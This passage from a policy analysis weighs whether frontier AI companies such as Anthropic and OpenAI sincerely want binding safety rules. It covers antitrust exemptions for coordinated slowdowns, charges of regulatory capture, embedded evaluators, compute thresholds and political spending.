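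Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. He asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", which the government would not have to attend. Altman saw no need to wait for a waiver before starting work on safety. They may both be right, because sharing test methods carries much less legal risk than agreeing to delay a product. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the argument about a waiver implies.

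Antitrust experts mostly oppose an exemption. *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of them about it in November. Most thought courts could already tell genuine safety cooperation from a cartel, but guidance from government antitrust agencies would help. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications".

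Another expert warned that the law might not allow a court to weigh safety against lost competition at all. This expert cited a 1978 Supreme Court case in which a society of engineers had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap work would endanger the public. The Court rejected that defence. A third expert thought major AI developers had already shown that safety did not drive them, and preferred direct regulation to any exemption.

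Guidance can be too slow for urgent matters. Just Security notes that the agencies often take months to review a proposed collaboration. Companies share some safety information through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, but SpaceXAI is not a member.

Congress had begun to consider an exemption before Amodei asked for one. In July Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026). Google's head of government affairs praised the bill in a statement released by the Office of Senator Banks (2026), saying it would help companies share intelligence about threats and work together on standards. According to PolicyRisk's summary, to be protected, companies facing a lawsuit would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and only for security, and they still could not fix prices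 or divide up markets.

A similar text, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, expressly covers companies that coordinate delays to reduce AI security risks. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators also tried to add a narrow antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill.

Antitrust exemptions face political opposition, however. Senator Josh Hawley told a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate free of antitrust law. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for more regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse".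 In October, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that the companies had sought a broad exemption to permit a coordinated slowdown, which went further than the waiver Amodei described in his essay.

The two requests are compatible, though Ferguson's suspicion is understandable. A developer that doubted only some of its rivals would want a waiver so that companies could promise restraint to one another, and regulation to bind those that refused to promise or broke their word.

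In *Mike Johnson Told the AI Companies to Regulate Themselves*, Saunders (2026) recounts that David Sacks, who designed the Trump administration's hands-off approach to AI, told the companies to go ahead and slow down, and to "stop pretending" that they needed permission. Sacks is right that each company can slow down alone, but in a stag hunt it won't unless it expects its rivals to follow. Saunders adds that another official, Kevin Hassett, wanted the private sector to run any slowdown. If an administration wants this but refuses an exemption, each company has to act separately, even though the companies would slow down only as a group.

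The legal problem explains the request for a waiver but not the rest of what Amodei wants. Companies that needed only permission to talk would not ask for the government to have the power to stop their training runs.

### Protection from investors

A chief executive who fears catastrophe may have stag hunt preferences while the company's shareholders would rather race. The shareholders may consider only the lost revenue, especially if they plan to hold their shares briefly or think the danger is exaggerated. A law would let the executive hold back without having to persuade them. It would also bind rivals, so shareholders would have less reason to move their money to a faster company.

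The timing fits this explanation. Anthropic asked for power over the release of models in June, when it was still a private company, and for limits on training and speed in November, when its shares were trading. But its leaders' view of the danger also changed in between. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, whose directors may weigh the public interest against profit, so it needs this protection less than an ordinary company would. And investors did not punish its November announcement; the share price rose that day.

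Zuckerberg's opposition also fits the explanation. He holds a majority of the votes at Meta and could slow the company down without other shareholders' approval. But he has said he disagrees with a coordinated slowdown, which is reason enough for him not to want a law that imposes one.

### Would rules protect the incumbents?

Sacks offers a less flattering explanation, accusing Amodei of "regulatory capture". By this he means using fear of AI to obtain strict rules that only Anthropic can easily comply with, so that start-ups and makers of freely available models drop out. Ben Horowitz, whose investment firm Andreessen Horowitz backs many start-ups, makes a similar charge. Strict rules could plausibly have this effect, because much of the cost of lawyers, auditors and paperwork is the same for a small company as for a large one. Sacks calls the kind of agency Amodei wants "a DMV for AI",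 after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicts long waits for approval.

In *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, Kahn (2026) reports Amodei's reply that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow frontier companies down while giving smaller competitors an advantage. Many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training, or apply only to the most capable models. Kahn thinks regulation and competition can coexist, and observes that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules.

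The texts mostly support Amodei. SB 53 puts its main duties on companies with revenue above $500 million. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill for national rules introduced in July, would also vary its requirements with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Amodei wants federal law to set mainly a minimum that states could exceed, and he doesn't think complying with it should protect a company from lawsuits. A company seeking a monopoly would more likely ask for a single national standard that states couldn't exceed, and for immunity if it complied.

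Sacks made a more specific objection in October, when a bill written by Anthropic was circulating in Congress. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that the draft treated any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations as a frontier model. The threshold in SB 53 is ten times higher. Sacks accepted that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but thought the draft would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

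He has a point about any fixed threshold. If the cost of computing halved every two years, a training run that cost $40 million today would cost $10 million in four years, and a rule aimed at the largest firms would then cover much smaller ones. A threshold that rose over time or also required high revenue would avoid this.

Exempting small firms creates a problem for a stag hunt, however, because a start-up with a clever method or enough borrowed computing power could be the one developer that keeps racing. A threshold based on capability handles this better than one based on revenue, because it exempts a small firm only until its models become dangerous. A capability threshold would also let lagging firms catch up while the leaders waited, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to hold them back.

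Karpf's version of the charge is that Amodei sincerely wants safety but asks only for regulation that gives Anthropic an advantage, such as making its rivals adopt tests and audits that it already carries out. That rule would cost Anthropic little and its rivals more. But a developer with stag hunt preferences would ask for the same rule, because it wants its rivals to match its restraint, so we can infer little about why a company proposed a rule from who gains by it.

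Karpf's main objection is that Amodei wants society to trust the industry to police itself. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that the government requires banks to accept those supervisors and can impose heavy fines. Without that backing, he expects poorly paid evaluators to apply for jobs at the companies they inspect, and well-paid ones to depend on the companies' backers. He compares the arrangement to Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, failed to stop its fraud. He also cites the writer SE Gyges, who objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

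Anthropic's power to revoke its evaluators' access undermines reassurance less than it might seem, because rivals would notice if the company used it. Evaluators who stayed but became too friendly with the company would be a bigger problem, because rivals would go on trusting their reports.

Amodei has since accepted much of Karpf's argument. In November he wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution", and he asked for a law requiring embedded evaluators. But a mandate would not by itself settle who pays the evaluators or whether they can later work for the company. Karpf's remaining complaint, that the industry should not design its own regulation, applies to any bill Anthropic writes, however strict.

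### Are the companies serious?

A company can easily support a law that it doesn't expect to pass. When Amodei published his June proposal, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* said it went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington, and predicted that critics would call it a marketing ploy. OpenAI's record gives sceptics some support. In 2024, a California bill was close to becoming law, but the company preferred federal rules, which Congress was not about to pass.

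Political spending is better evidence, since donors give up money and tend to back candidates who might win. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that opposes strict state laws on AI, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments and said it had raised $125 million by the end of the year. Its backers include Andreessen Horowitz and, in a personal capacity, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safety rules. These figures predate most of the 2026 campaign.

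Anthropic's donation makes it less likely that its calls for binding rules are only for show. Brockman's is harder to interpret. Leading the Future says it wants a national framework, and so does OpenAI, so he may prefer one federal law to fifty state ones. But a donor who wanted binding rules soon would not normally pay to defeat the politicians passing them.

The laws that companies have accepted so far require little. According to Kahn, Bloomberg reported in August that Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year. At that rate, the largest fine for one violation of SB 53 equals about eight minutes of revenue. Anthropic's support for SB 53 shows that it was willing to be open about its safety work, but the law doesn't forbid racing, and the fines would hardly deter a company that stood to gain much by breaking it.

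Stronger laws may soon be a real possibility, because Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 and Stanton reports that Senate Democrats plan comprehensive AI legislation. President Trump could veto it, and if he seems certain to, companies can keep supporting strict rules at little risk. Their behaviour would reveal more if a bill had enough votes to override a veto, or if a large state adopted Amodei's principles, which he also intends for states. A company that wanted its rivals bound would then help to close the gaps in the bill, including any that favoured it.
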